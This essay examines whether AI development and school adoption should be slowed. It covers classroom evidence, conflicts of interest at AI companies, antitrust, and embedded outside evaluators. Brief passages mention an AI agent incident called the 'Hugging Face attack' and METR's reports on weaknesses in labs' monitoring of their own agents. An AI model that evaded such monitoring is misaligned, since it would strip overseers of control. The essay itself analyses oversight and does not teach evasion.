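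The two groups differ in what would change their minds. Good trial results could persuade Winthrop or Reich to stop waiting. The Common Dreams essay accepts that some studies report gains, but argues that learning outcomes can't settle who should own a university's teaching systems or what student work a company may collect. The philosopher Gert Biesta has another reason for caution that better test scores wouldn't remove. In Tubali's *The philosopher who wants schools to slow kids down*, Biesta describes a craft lesson in which children got cardboard, glue and sticks but no example to copy. He values the moment when a child doesn't know what to make. A tool that shortened that moment would spoil the lesson even if every child made a better model. Biesta would still allow AI as one tool among others.

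Critics also disagree about pilot programmes. Those who want to wait for evidence need some students to try the tools, but Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group, told Education Week (2026) that the city's high-school pilots will make students "guinea pigs for big tech".

Some refusals are narrower, covering only one classroom or subject. In *AI Has a Place in Education, Just Not in My Classroom*, seventh-grade literacy teacher Court Shuller defends a low-tech classroom without asking other teachers to copy it. Klein reported that students on an advisory board in Umatilla, Oregon, wanted AI kept out of writing classes except for early brainstorming, though some had liked chatbot tutors.

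Putting the burden of proof on new teaching methods makes sense when a mistake would be hard to undo. But existing teaching can also fail children. Only 31 per cent of New York State's fourth-graders were proficient in reading in 2024, according to Weber. A school that demands strong evidence for AI and none for its present methods may keep a bad method just because it is old.

### Film, television and computers

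Reich has never found a country, state or city that rapidly adopted a new digital technology in its schools and saw lasting benefits for students. Weber's brief goes back further, to film in the 1920s:

| Technology | What happened | Evidence on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Film | Thomas Edison predicted in 1922 that it would allow "one hundred percent efficiency" in education, but few classrooms used it | No evidence of gains |
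| Television | The US government had spent over $100 million on educational broadcasting by 1971 | No corresponding gains |
| Computers | In a 1999 study of Silicon Valley schools, fewer than 10 per cent of teachers used them weekly in lessons | No evidence of gains |
| One Laptop per Child, from 2005 | The project gave millions of devices to children in developing countries | No academic gains in randomised trials |
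| iPads in Los Angeles, from 2013 | The district began a $1.3 billion plan for 640,000 students, who got round the security filters within days | No evidence of gains |

This record doesn't show that slow adopters did better. If a technology does nothing for learning, students in fast and slow schools learn the same amount, but the slow schools have saved money. In Los Angeles, waiting would have saved about $2,000 a student. The way teachers work may partly explain the lack of learning gains. Reich told MIT News that teachers first use a new technology to do what they were already doing, and need time, practice and coaching to find better uses.

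AI could break this pattern. Earlier technologies left the thinking to the student, as Weber points out, while a chatbot can complete the whole assignment, so it can do more harm than a film projector could. It may also help more, because it can respond to a student's mistake and a film can't. The record gives schools good reason to distrust sellers' promises, but it is weaker evidence about what AI will do for learning.

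### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge of Aston University described a problem with controlling new technology. At first, people can easily change a technology but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, people have built so much around it that change has become "expensive, difficult, and time-consuming".

Mobile phones fit this description better than classroom film does. A school could easily stop using film, but students had organised much of their lives around phones and social media before researchers documented the effects on attention and mental health. Schools could come to depend on AI in a similar way. Once a university builds its courses on one company's platform, leaving is disruptive, and the company has more power to raise prices or change the rules.

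Delay alone doesn't solve the problem, because people have to use a tool to discover its effects. Collingridge favoured decisions that are easy to correct later. A district could apply this by trying a tool in a few classes, signing one-year contracts and making sure that teachers could still run the course without it. If a district with 1,000 classes tried a harmful tool in 20 of them, 98 per cent of classes would avoid the harm. Students in the other 20 would still bear it, as Clancy fears, and cancelling the contract within a year wouldn't restore the reading practice they had missed.

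A school also can't fully control when AI arrives. Reich calls AI an "arrival technology" because students and teachers start using it without waiting for the school to adopt it. Barnard, Fesler and Loeb's *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* cites a 2025 survey by the research organisation RAND in which 54 per cent of middle and high school students said they used AI for school. The school can still choose what it buys, teaches and requires, but it may have to make those choices before it has good evidence.

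### A hospital committee and a writers' union

Hospitals have long had committees that choose which drugs their doctors can routinely prescribe, and some have set up similar committees for AI. The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from Epic Systems, a medical records company, to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, Covid-19 changed the kinds of patients the hospital saw and what a fever was likely to mean, and the model began to raise false alarms. The hospital's AI committee took the model out of use, as Samuel Finlayson and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021.

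That year Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, based on 38,455 earlier stays at the same hospital. The model missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases, although it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it would rate the patient with sepsis as higher risk 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Epic had reported 76 to 83 per cent on the same measure.

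This strongly supports testing a seller's claims locally. But hundreds of American hospitals had installed the model by the time the study appeared, which shows how slowly the results of such tests can spread. Testing is also harder for schools, because a school may need years to learn whether its students can reason unaided, while a hospital usually learns within days whether a patient had sepsis.

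The Writers Guild of America, the union of American film and television writers, got control over AI by bargaining. Its members went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Under the resulting contract, a studio could not require writers to use AI software and had to tell them if any material it gave them came from AI. A writer could choose to use AI if the studio agreed. The two sides settled who could require AI's use without having to settle whether it writes good scripts, much as the Common Dreams essay wants universities to do.

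In Michigan, a committee decided on behalf of patients, while the writers decided for themselves through their union and could refuse to work until the studios agreed. Students have no comparable power. A teachers' union could bargain for limits on AI in schools, but it answers to teachers, whose interests sometimes differ from those of students. The two groups' interests would conflict, for example, over a tool that helped children learn but reduced the need for teachers.

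### Unequal access, hidden use and repeated work

Weber opposes bans because they apply only to some children. She said in September that children outside public schools will probably learn to use AI and that those in public schools will be "the ones that are left behind", according to Townhall. Other critics expect poorer children to lose the most. Third Way's *Optimizing AI’s Role in K-12 Education* predicts the largest gains from AI in low-income areas and under-resourced schools. Jaime Casap, in *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?*, cites New Mexico, which has been under a court order since 2018 to serve its most underserved students better. In 2025 the state turned to an AI tool that screens children's reading. A blanket ban could stop schools from using such a tool, though Winthrop's exceptions could allow it.

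Delaying an AI tutor that works is unfair to poorer children, who have to wait while richer parents buy one. But if the tutor weakens learning, a delay protects the children whose families are least able to pay for extra teaching to make up for it. Fast adoption can also widen gaps, because better-off schools and families tend to take up educational technology most readily, as Reich has found. The fairness objection to delay is therefore strongest for tools that already have good evidence behind them, and a school that followed its own evidence would not keep those out.

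Weber also warns that a ban may move AI use out of adults' sight. "We're not banning it from their entire environment," she said. "We're banning it from schools." Teachers can show students where a chatbot goes wrong without giving them one, so a ban on student use need not end that teaching. Weber's own plan allows no student use before third grade. In grades three to five, students first do a task themselves, and the teacher then shows them an AI-generated answer to criticise. New York's rules keep students from using generative AI through eighth grade and allow limited pilots in high school. Weber has criticised the city, but she disagrees with it mainly about grades three to eight. Her warning applies more strongly to a school that forbids AI and never discusses it.

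Another objection to leaving the decision to each school or district is the amount of work involved. A district that spent ten hours assessing each of 2,700 tools would need more than 13 people working full time for a year. If all of the roughly 13,000 school districts in the United States did this separately, the total would be about 175,000 years of work, much of it spent on the same tools. Small districts couldn't afford the staff and would probably end up trusting the seller.

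Schools could share much of the work of evaluating AI tools. *Gap Analysis Brief 2026* (2026), from CRPE, a research centre on public education, suggests large networks of states and districts committed to a high standard of quality. One member could check a tool's privacy and security for all the others. Fourteen schools that each contributed 30 lab reports to each pile could detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which a single teacher would miss. Each school would still have to judge whether a tool suited its own students and lessons, and could reject one the network had approved.

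## Whether companies that profit from AI can be trusted to slow it

Outsiders can't test an AI company's claims about how fast its research is moving or whether it is safe to continue, the way a school can test a seller's claims about learning by trying the product on its own students. The people who know most about both questions work for the company, and many of them own shares in it. For this reason, some critics who accept that AI may need slowing don't want these people to set the pace.

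The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1993, defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as financial gain, tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare. A surgeon who owns shares in an implant maker has a conflict of interest even if she always chooses the best implant, because the definition concerns her position and not her conduct. Thompson considered a conflict more serious the more money is at stake, the more discretion the professional has and the less accountable she is to others.

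Anthropic's conflict is severe by those standards. Its initial public offering on 19 November 2026 raised $81 billion, the most on record, according to the Associated Press. No American law limits how fast it may train its next model. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public's interest alongside the shareholders'. But under Delaware law, which governs the company, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue the directors for getting that balance wrong.

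A conflict of interest is different from a coordination problem, where a company would slow down if its rivals did, and from bad faith, where a company says things it doesn't believe. If every other developer stopped tomorrow and could prove it, a company with only a coordination problem would stop too. A company with a conflict of interest might sincerely decide that its own models were safe enough to continue, and one acting in bad faith would promise to stop but carry on in secret.

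These problems need different remedies. An agreement among developers could solve the coordination problem, and penalties for false statements could deter bad faith. A conflict of interest remains until somebody else makes the decision or can check it. Removing the profit motive wouldn't end the race, since a charity might keep building for fear that a less careful developer would build the same technology first.

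### Why a sincere company could still misjudge

The objection to letting companies set the pace runs as follows:

1. Slowing down costs the company money.
2. The company alone judges when it needs to slow down.
3. Outsiders cannot check that judgement.
4. The judgement is therefore unreliable, even when the people making it are sincere.

Anthropic acknowledged to investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue, Tech Trenches reported. Safety can also protect profits. John Strand, who owns a security firm, argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that models going rogue are a business risk. But a company has much less commercial reason to prevent harm to people who are neither its customers nor able to sue it.

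Only Anthropic can decide whether its safety policy requires it to act. The policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR, the nonprofit that measured Anthropic's progress, wrote that the company appeared to have crossed that threshold already, based on her reading of the policy and METR's November report. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a separate report on where the company stood against its policy.

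Anthropic's redactions left other outsiders in a worse position. In the reply that ETV Bharat printed, McCandlish gave commercial sensitivity as one reason for the redactions. That may be a sound reason, but METR acknowledged that the public had to trust its judgement more than would be ideal, Infobae reported.

Research on auditors supports the claim that sincerity isn't enough. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore described one study in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2002. They had 139 professional auditors judge five ambiguous accounting cases. Half imagined working for the company under audit, and the other half imagined working for a company that did business with it. Those who imagined working for the audited company were about 30 per cent more likely to find that its accounts followed the rules.

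A 2010 paper by Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Bazerman, *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, found that people who had taken one side in a business valuation remained biased towards that side even when they gave private estimates and stood to earn money for accuracy. They seem to have believed their own slanted figures. Someone at an AI company deciding whether an ambiguous test result justifies a costly delay could make the same kind of error without lying. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, described the danger in 2024 in Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*: "If there are no hard constraints, then it is easy to do motivated reasoning".

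Telling the public about a conflict of interest may not help much. Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers estimated the value of coins in jars seen only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who saw the jars up close sent the volunteers suggestions. The researchers paid some advisers when the volunteers' estimates were accurate and others when the estimates were high.

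| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | About $16 | About $14 |
| A high estimate, which the volunteer didn't know | About $20 | About $17 |
| A high estimate, which the volunteer knew | About $24 | About $18 |

Advisers exaggerated more once the volunteers knew about the conflict, and the volunteers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Disclosure can work better when advisers are free to avoid the conflict. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that advisers who would have to disclose a conflict often avoided having one. An AI company can't do that without giving up its business. Readers of its prospectus know that it profits from AI, but they still can't inspect its systems for themselves.

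The experiments involved small payments and little danger, while people at AI companies may fear for their own lives if a model goes wrong. That fear would work against the financial incentive, but nobody has measured the relative strength of the two. The studies are reason to expect some bias towards continuing development, but they can't show that any particular decision was wrong.

### Too little slowing, or slowing for profit

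Critics say AI companies will slow down too little because speed is profitable. Critics also accuse the companies of calling for a slowdown to shut out rivals or advertise how powerful their products are. Axios predicted in June that Amodei's call for mandatory testing would bring new accusations of this kind, and in September Klein reported that critics had the same suspicion.

Both accusations can be true because companies may gain from slowing down together, even though a company that slows down alone loses money. Suppose two developers each spend $30 billion a year on research to keep up with each other. If both cut that to $15 billion and keep the same customers at the same prices, each saves $15 billion. A company could therefore push hard for joint limits while doing very little on its own.

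Tech Trenches cites the timing of Amodei's pacing essays as evidence of self-interest. He published the first ten days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and the second 11 days after the company's shares began trading. The newsletter admits that it can't prove anyone planned this. With so many events, a match was likely anyway. From September to November, 70 of the 91 days fell within 11 days of at least one of just four dates, so a randomly chosen day would have matched about three times in four. Those dates were the Opus release on 22 September, the public prospectus on 26 October, the releases on 9 November and the listing on 19 November.

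Outlook India found no evidence in September that Amodei had timed his first essay to the share offering. Alberto considers Amodei mostly honest and points out that he wanted safety regulation long before he had the power to impose any. This is a good answer to the charge of bad faith, but not to the conflict-of-interest objection, which doesn't assume he is insincere.

The contents of a proposed law are better evidence of whether it serves the industry than its timing is. Economists call it "regulatory capture" when rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are supposed to restrain. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. One way to do so is through rules that impose a fixed cost, which is a greater burden on smaller companies. If the paperwork for a new safety rule costs every developer $25 million a year,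 that is 5 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.05 per cent for one earning $50 billion.

Amodei's answer is to exempt smaller companies, as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do for those with less than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Lawfare, start-ups say these exemptions don't spare them the burden. A larger customer might, for example, expect a small company to follow the same rules as everyone else. In Townhall, Melissa Henson of Concerned Women for America raised a similar worry about schools, objecting to Microsoft helping to write a safety standard for classroom AI when it could profit from schools adopting AI.

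Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described such alliances in his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Baptists supported laws against Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable public argument for them. Bootleggers supported the same laws because they closed the bootleggers' legal competitors for a day.

Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers for profit. In the AI debate, campaigners who fear extinction are like the Baptists, and a leading developer that hopes to hold back smaller rivals would be like the bootleggers. A developer's staff could include both kinds of people, and one person could have both motives. The bootleggers' support didn't show that the Sunday laws were bad, though. To find out whom a law serves, one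 has to look at the clauses on which the two groups would disagree, such as those that set who pays for tests and who can stop a model.

On 16 October, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and the full 37 pages became public three days later. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. Anthropic soon said it would revise the part about state rules, and in his November essay Amodei called for much stronger blocking powers and for letting states go further.

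The draft supports the accusation that Anthropic would slow AI too little better than the accusation that it wants to shut out rivals, because it would have made it hard for the government to stop any developer, large or small. Anthropic might have chosen modest terms because it thought only a modest bill could pass, which would be a reasonable tactic. If Anthropic lobbied for a bill with the powers in Amodei's essay, that would be good evidence that the company wants outsiders to be able to stop it.

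### Why competitors may not be allowed to agree

On 18 September 2026, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent all such subscribers in the country. They claim that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow AI down, which would give subscribers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They trace the alleged coordination back to the employees' letter of July, but date most of it to 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei's essay within hours.

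The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The subscribers argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. A 1978 Supreme Court ruling gives them a strong precedent. The National Society of Professional Engineers had argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work, but the court ruled that the society couldn't defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

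The subscribers will have more trouble proving that the companies agreed to anything. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* in 2007, plaintiffs have had to allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, because competitors may act alike for separate reasons. Musk replied only "Dario is right". Altman endorsed pacing and promised to admit outside evaluators, but none of the public replies set a speed, a date or a limit. If the companies later signed a joint limit on training, the subscribers' case would be much stronger.

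Courts have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors to slow a technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting it. Competitors who can agree to slow a dangerous technology can also agree to slow the work that would make it safer, and outsiders may struggle to tell which they have done.

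The subscribers suing the AI companies don't object to a company slowing down on its own. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Courts generally protect such requests even when competitors make them together. Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a law before starting work.

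Altman is right about work that each company can do alone, such as admitting evaluators. But companies that privately agreed to a binding limit on everyone's speed would risk having to pay customers three times their losses, the standard award in a private antitrust case. The legal risk is therefore highest for the kind of slowdown that would best solve the coordination problem, unless the government approves it.

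### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That condition makes sense if rivals won't pause too, since stopping while level with a less careful one could make things worse. But Anthropic measures its own lead, and if leads are as short as Amodei says, the condition for a pause might seldom be met.

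OpenAI's record includes two pauses in training. By its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026), it stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, after the attack on Hugging Face, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. The wider halt and the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra followed in September.

The table sets out what each step cost and who had power over it.

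| Step in 2026 | Released during it or soon after | Cost to the company | Who could verify it | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **February:** Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Claude Opus 4.6 | None, and it avoided a possible future cost | Anyone who compared the two policies | Anthropic |
| **February to June:** Anthropic holds back Mythos | Claude Opus 4.7 | Much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's estimate | Outsiders in part, since Anthropic announced the model in April | Anthropic |
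| **August:** OpenAI pauses some training | GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September | Two weeks of that training | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| **September:** OpenAI halts training and tool use for its most capable models | GPT-6 Astra stays on sale | Unknown | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| **September:** OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November | Sales of a newer model for some weeks | Anyone, though only OpenAI could verify the reason | OpenAI |
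| **November to January:** Anthropic delays pretraining | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November | At least six weeks on its next generation | Anthropic, and any evaluator it allows to check | Anthropic |

Anthropic seems to have lost the most sales by holding back Mythos, and customers could see that the model wasn't generally available. Customers could also see that OpenAI had "shelved" GPT-6.1 Astra, but they could still buy GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI probably lost fewer sales than that word implies.

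The delay in pretraining is harder to judge. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or will see the run begin. The prospectus had listed a delay of "more than a month", to protect the model's weights from theft, among the risks to investors. The delay is unlikely to be invented, because a company can be sued over false statements in a prospectus. But outsiders can't tell from this whether the security work needed six weeks, or whether Anthropic would have been ready to start in November without it.

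Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. But MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced index funds to buy them, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. If the stock market rewarded caution, the conflict of interest would be weaker, but one day's trading can't establish that it does.

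Anthropic also continued to train models while its chief executive asked the industry to slow down. METR found three unreleased models whose training finished in July, August to September, and September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Critics can read this as hypocrisy, but the training dates alone can't rule out that Anthropic would slow down if its rivals did too, or that profit had distorted its judgement.

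Anthropic had also changed earlier promises. In its 2023 policy, it promised to define the safety level ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3, the level below. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without fully meeting that promise. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that, according to a spokesperson, an October 2024 revision had replaced the old policy. The company later added that it had defined capability thresholds for ASL-4, though these lacked the detailed warning tests it had first promised. Its website linked to a document marking the change, but the main list of revisions did not mention the change.

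Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, gives the best defence of such revisions. He compares safety commitments to the first version of a product, which a company releases early and improves as it finds faults. He says perfecting the commitments first could take decades. He would judge a company by how often it revises its commitments and whether it resolves the questions it left open. Karnofsky has a personal interest, since he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at the company.

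His argument is persuasive when a commitment turns out to measure the wrong thing. It is less persuasive when a company weakens a commitment because keeping it would cost too much, which is when the public most needs the company to keep it. Under present policies, the company itself decides which of these reasons applies. An outside body could help to separate the two cases if it had to approve any revision that weakens a commitment.

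### Evaluators inside the companies

The main way to let outsiders check is to use embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with nearly the same access as an employee. Tests just before release come too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose earlier in development. Outsiders also need to examine how the company monitors its models and responds to warning signs, because a model's safety depends partly on both. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is sound.

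Amodei cites banking as a precedent, because government examiners work inside the largest banks. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic accepts that the comparison is imperfect. The company requires its own evaluators to have expertise, financial and operational independence from the company, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish.

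Six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, have had office space, company computers and access to internal systems at Anthropic since October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, their access is roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the redacted material. Clubic adds that Anthropic generally tries to share details of a model's architecture when the stakes justify it.

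These terms are better than the ones the companies first sought. On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still asking for strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight*. Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its discussions. Anthropic's less established evaluators still have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the lowest of three levels of access, which requires it to get Anthropic's approval before publishing.

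OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge to match Anthropic. He writes that a six-person team from Apollo will spend four months inside the company and publish two reports. OpenAI can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

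METR's earlier investigation of the Hugging Face attack, conducted with Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, shows a subtler pressure. The two groups said that, in writing and editing their report, they had considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They had planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, and received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on their last visit. They told Reuters that OpenAI's feedback affected the report's structure, emphasis and tone, but that they removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the confidential material OpenAI had redacted.

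An evaluator that needs a company's permission to return has a conflict of interest, because it has a reason to soften its language even if nobody asks it to. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes this case most harshly. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. It refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models. Anthropic can also end its arrangement with METR, while a bank can't opt out of legal supervision.

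Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR can't provide a meaningful check. METR has published reports of weaknesses its staff found in the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. In August it announced about $71 million in new funding commitments, which should make it easier for METR to stop working with a company that restricts it too much. It also found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, which was awkward for the company because its chief executive had just asked everyone to slow down.

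A stronger objection is that the team is too small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", since they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He wants the team to grow as models become more capable. With the right access, a small team could still verify narrow claims, such as when pretraining began and which jobs used a new model during Anthropic's 14-day wait. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay does not commit anyone to checking the 14 days or publishing a log.

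Banking also shows that finding a problem isn't enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that its supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. They had legal powers but failed to use them in time. METR has no power to stop anything at Anthropic, so its warnings would work only through publicity or the company's own decision to act.

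### Who pays the auditor and who can stop the company

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, suggests how to make outside audits more independent. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles when the true figure was 59 per cent. For a random group of plants, Esther Duflo and three colleagues instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants reduced their pollution.

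AI companies still choose their evaluators, although METR's refusal of cash avoids part of the problem seen in Gujarat. A government could collect a fee from every frontier developer and assign licensed evaluators itself. Because few people have the necessary skills, it might have only a handful of organisations to choose from at first. Reuters reports that more than 200 researchers have signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. A law could guarantee those conditions more firmly than a contract that either side can decline to renew.

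Liability would change a company's incentives by making it pay for harm. It works less well for disasters, because a company can't pay more than it is worth, and in the extreme case of extinction nobody would be left to sue. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected loss is only $1 billion a year. It would have no financial reason to spend $3 billion a year to remove the risk, even though society would gain if it did.

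Liability therefore isn't enough on its own, as both Amodei and thezvi accept. Only a law can take the final decision away from the company. An agency with the power to block a model would reduce the conflict of interest even if its officials knew less than the developer, because their salaries wouldn't depend on sales. The officials could have conflicts of their own, such as hoping for a later job at one of the companies, and a law would need to restrict those too.

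Amodei has accepted much of this argument. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, he wrote in June 2025 that companies might lose their incentive to be open about risks as models became more powerful, so legislation might become necessary. In his November 2026 essay he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Tech Trenches replied that Anthropic's own 14-day rule is exactly this kind of self-regulation. Amodei could answer that he offers the rule as an experiment while there is no law, and that a voluntary wait is better than none.

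Amodei also argues that Anthropic's record supports its strategy, because the company has many times given up revenue or large parts of its lead to keep to its mission. The delay to Mythos is a fair example, though the promise Anthropic dropped in February counts against him. Even a company that usually makes the right choice can change its policy, its managers or its view of how much it can give up. Critics who distrust Anthropic and executives who trust it therefore share a reason to want a legal limit, since it would still apply if the company changed its mind.

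## Whether slower adoption is better for students

A school can delay adopting AI without needing a new law or having to trust the companies that make it. Whether the delay helps students depends on how AI affects their learning, and study results are mixed. Teenagers who practised with an ordinary chatbot learned less, but students who worked with a guided AI tutor sometimes learned more. Few researchers have retested the students months later.

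### Why good work can hide poor learning

A good essay is no longer fair evidence that the student could write one, because a chatbot may have written it.

Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to something outside one's head, such as a shopping list, a calculator or a chatbot. Weber warns that people who do this are less likely to do the thinking they would need to complete the task alone. Offloading is often useful. A physics student who leaves long division to a calculator has more attention for the physics. But offloading harms learning when the student hands over the skill that the exercise is supposed to build.

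The timing of a test can also change which study method looks better, even without AI. In 2006 the psychologists Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students either reread a passage or try to recall it from memory. After five minutes the rereaders remembered more (81 per cent against 75), but after a week they remembered less (42 per cent against 56).

### The Turkish experiment

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, reports the best-known experiment on chatbots and schoolwork. Nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 took part, in about 50 maths classes at one large Turkish high school, in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the students practised on set problems and took a closed-book exam on very similar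 ones.

The researchers divided the classes into three groups, which differed only in the practice period. One group had its textbook and notes. Another also had "GPT Base", a chat program much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The last had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model with extra instructions to give hints and withhold the answer. Teachers also supplied it with the correct solutions and common student mistakes.

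The preprint, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the average scores of the textbook group and the estimated effect of each program. Adding them together produces these scores out of 100:

| Group | Practice, with help | Exam, alone |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

A head teacher who tried the plain chatbot and looked only at the practice problems would see scores 48 per cent higher than with textbooks, and the trial would look like a success. On the exam at the end of the same session, scores would be 17 per cent lower. The guarded tutor would raise practice scores by 127 per cent but make almost no difference to the exam.

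Asking the students wouldn't have shown how the tools affected their learning. Those with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the guarded tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam than they would have without it.

The loss with the plain chatbot is real but uncertain in size, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 10 points. For the guarded tutor, the interval runs from 3 points worse to 2 points better, so the design removed most or all of the harm without producing a measurable benefit. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*) that the team had tested one tool with fairly simple instructions. The study also covered only one subject in one school, when chatbots were new to the students, and the exam came too soon after practice to measure what they remembered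 a month later.

### The study of 26,811 Chinese students

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed students for much longer. It used up to 30 months of records, ending in June 2025, for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 at nine schools in one county in central China. The students chose their own AI tools, most often Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek, and about 80 per cent had started using one by the end.

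The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. For students who began using AI in March 2024, for example, they measured how exam scores changed after February, then subtracted the change over the same months among students who never used AI. If users' scores fell from 100 to 82 while non-users' scores rose from 100 to 101, the estimated effect would be −19. The method assumes that both groups' scores would have changed by the same amount without AI. The two groups' scores had moved together before the users started, which supports that assumption.

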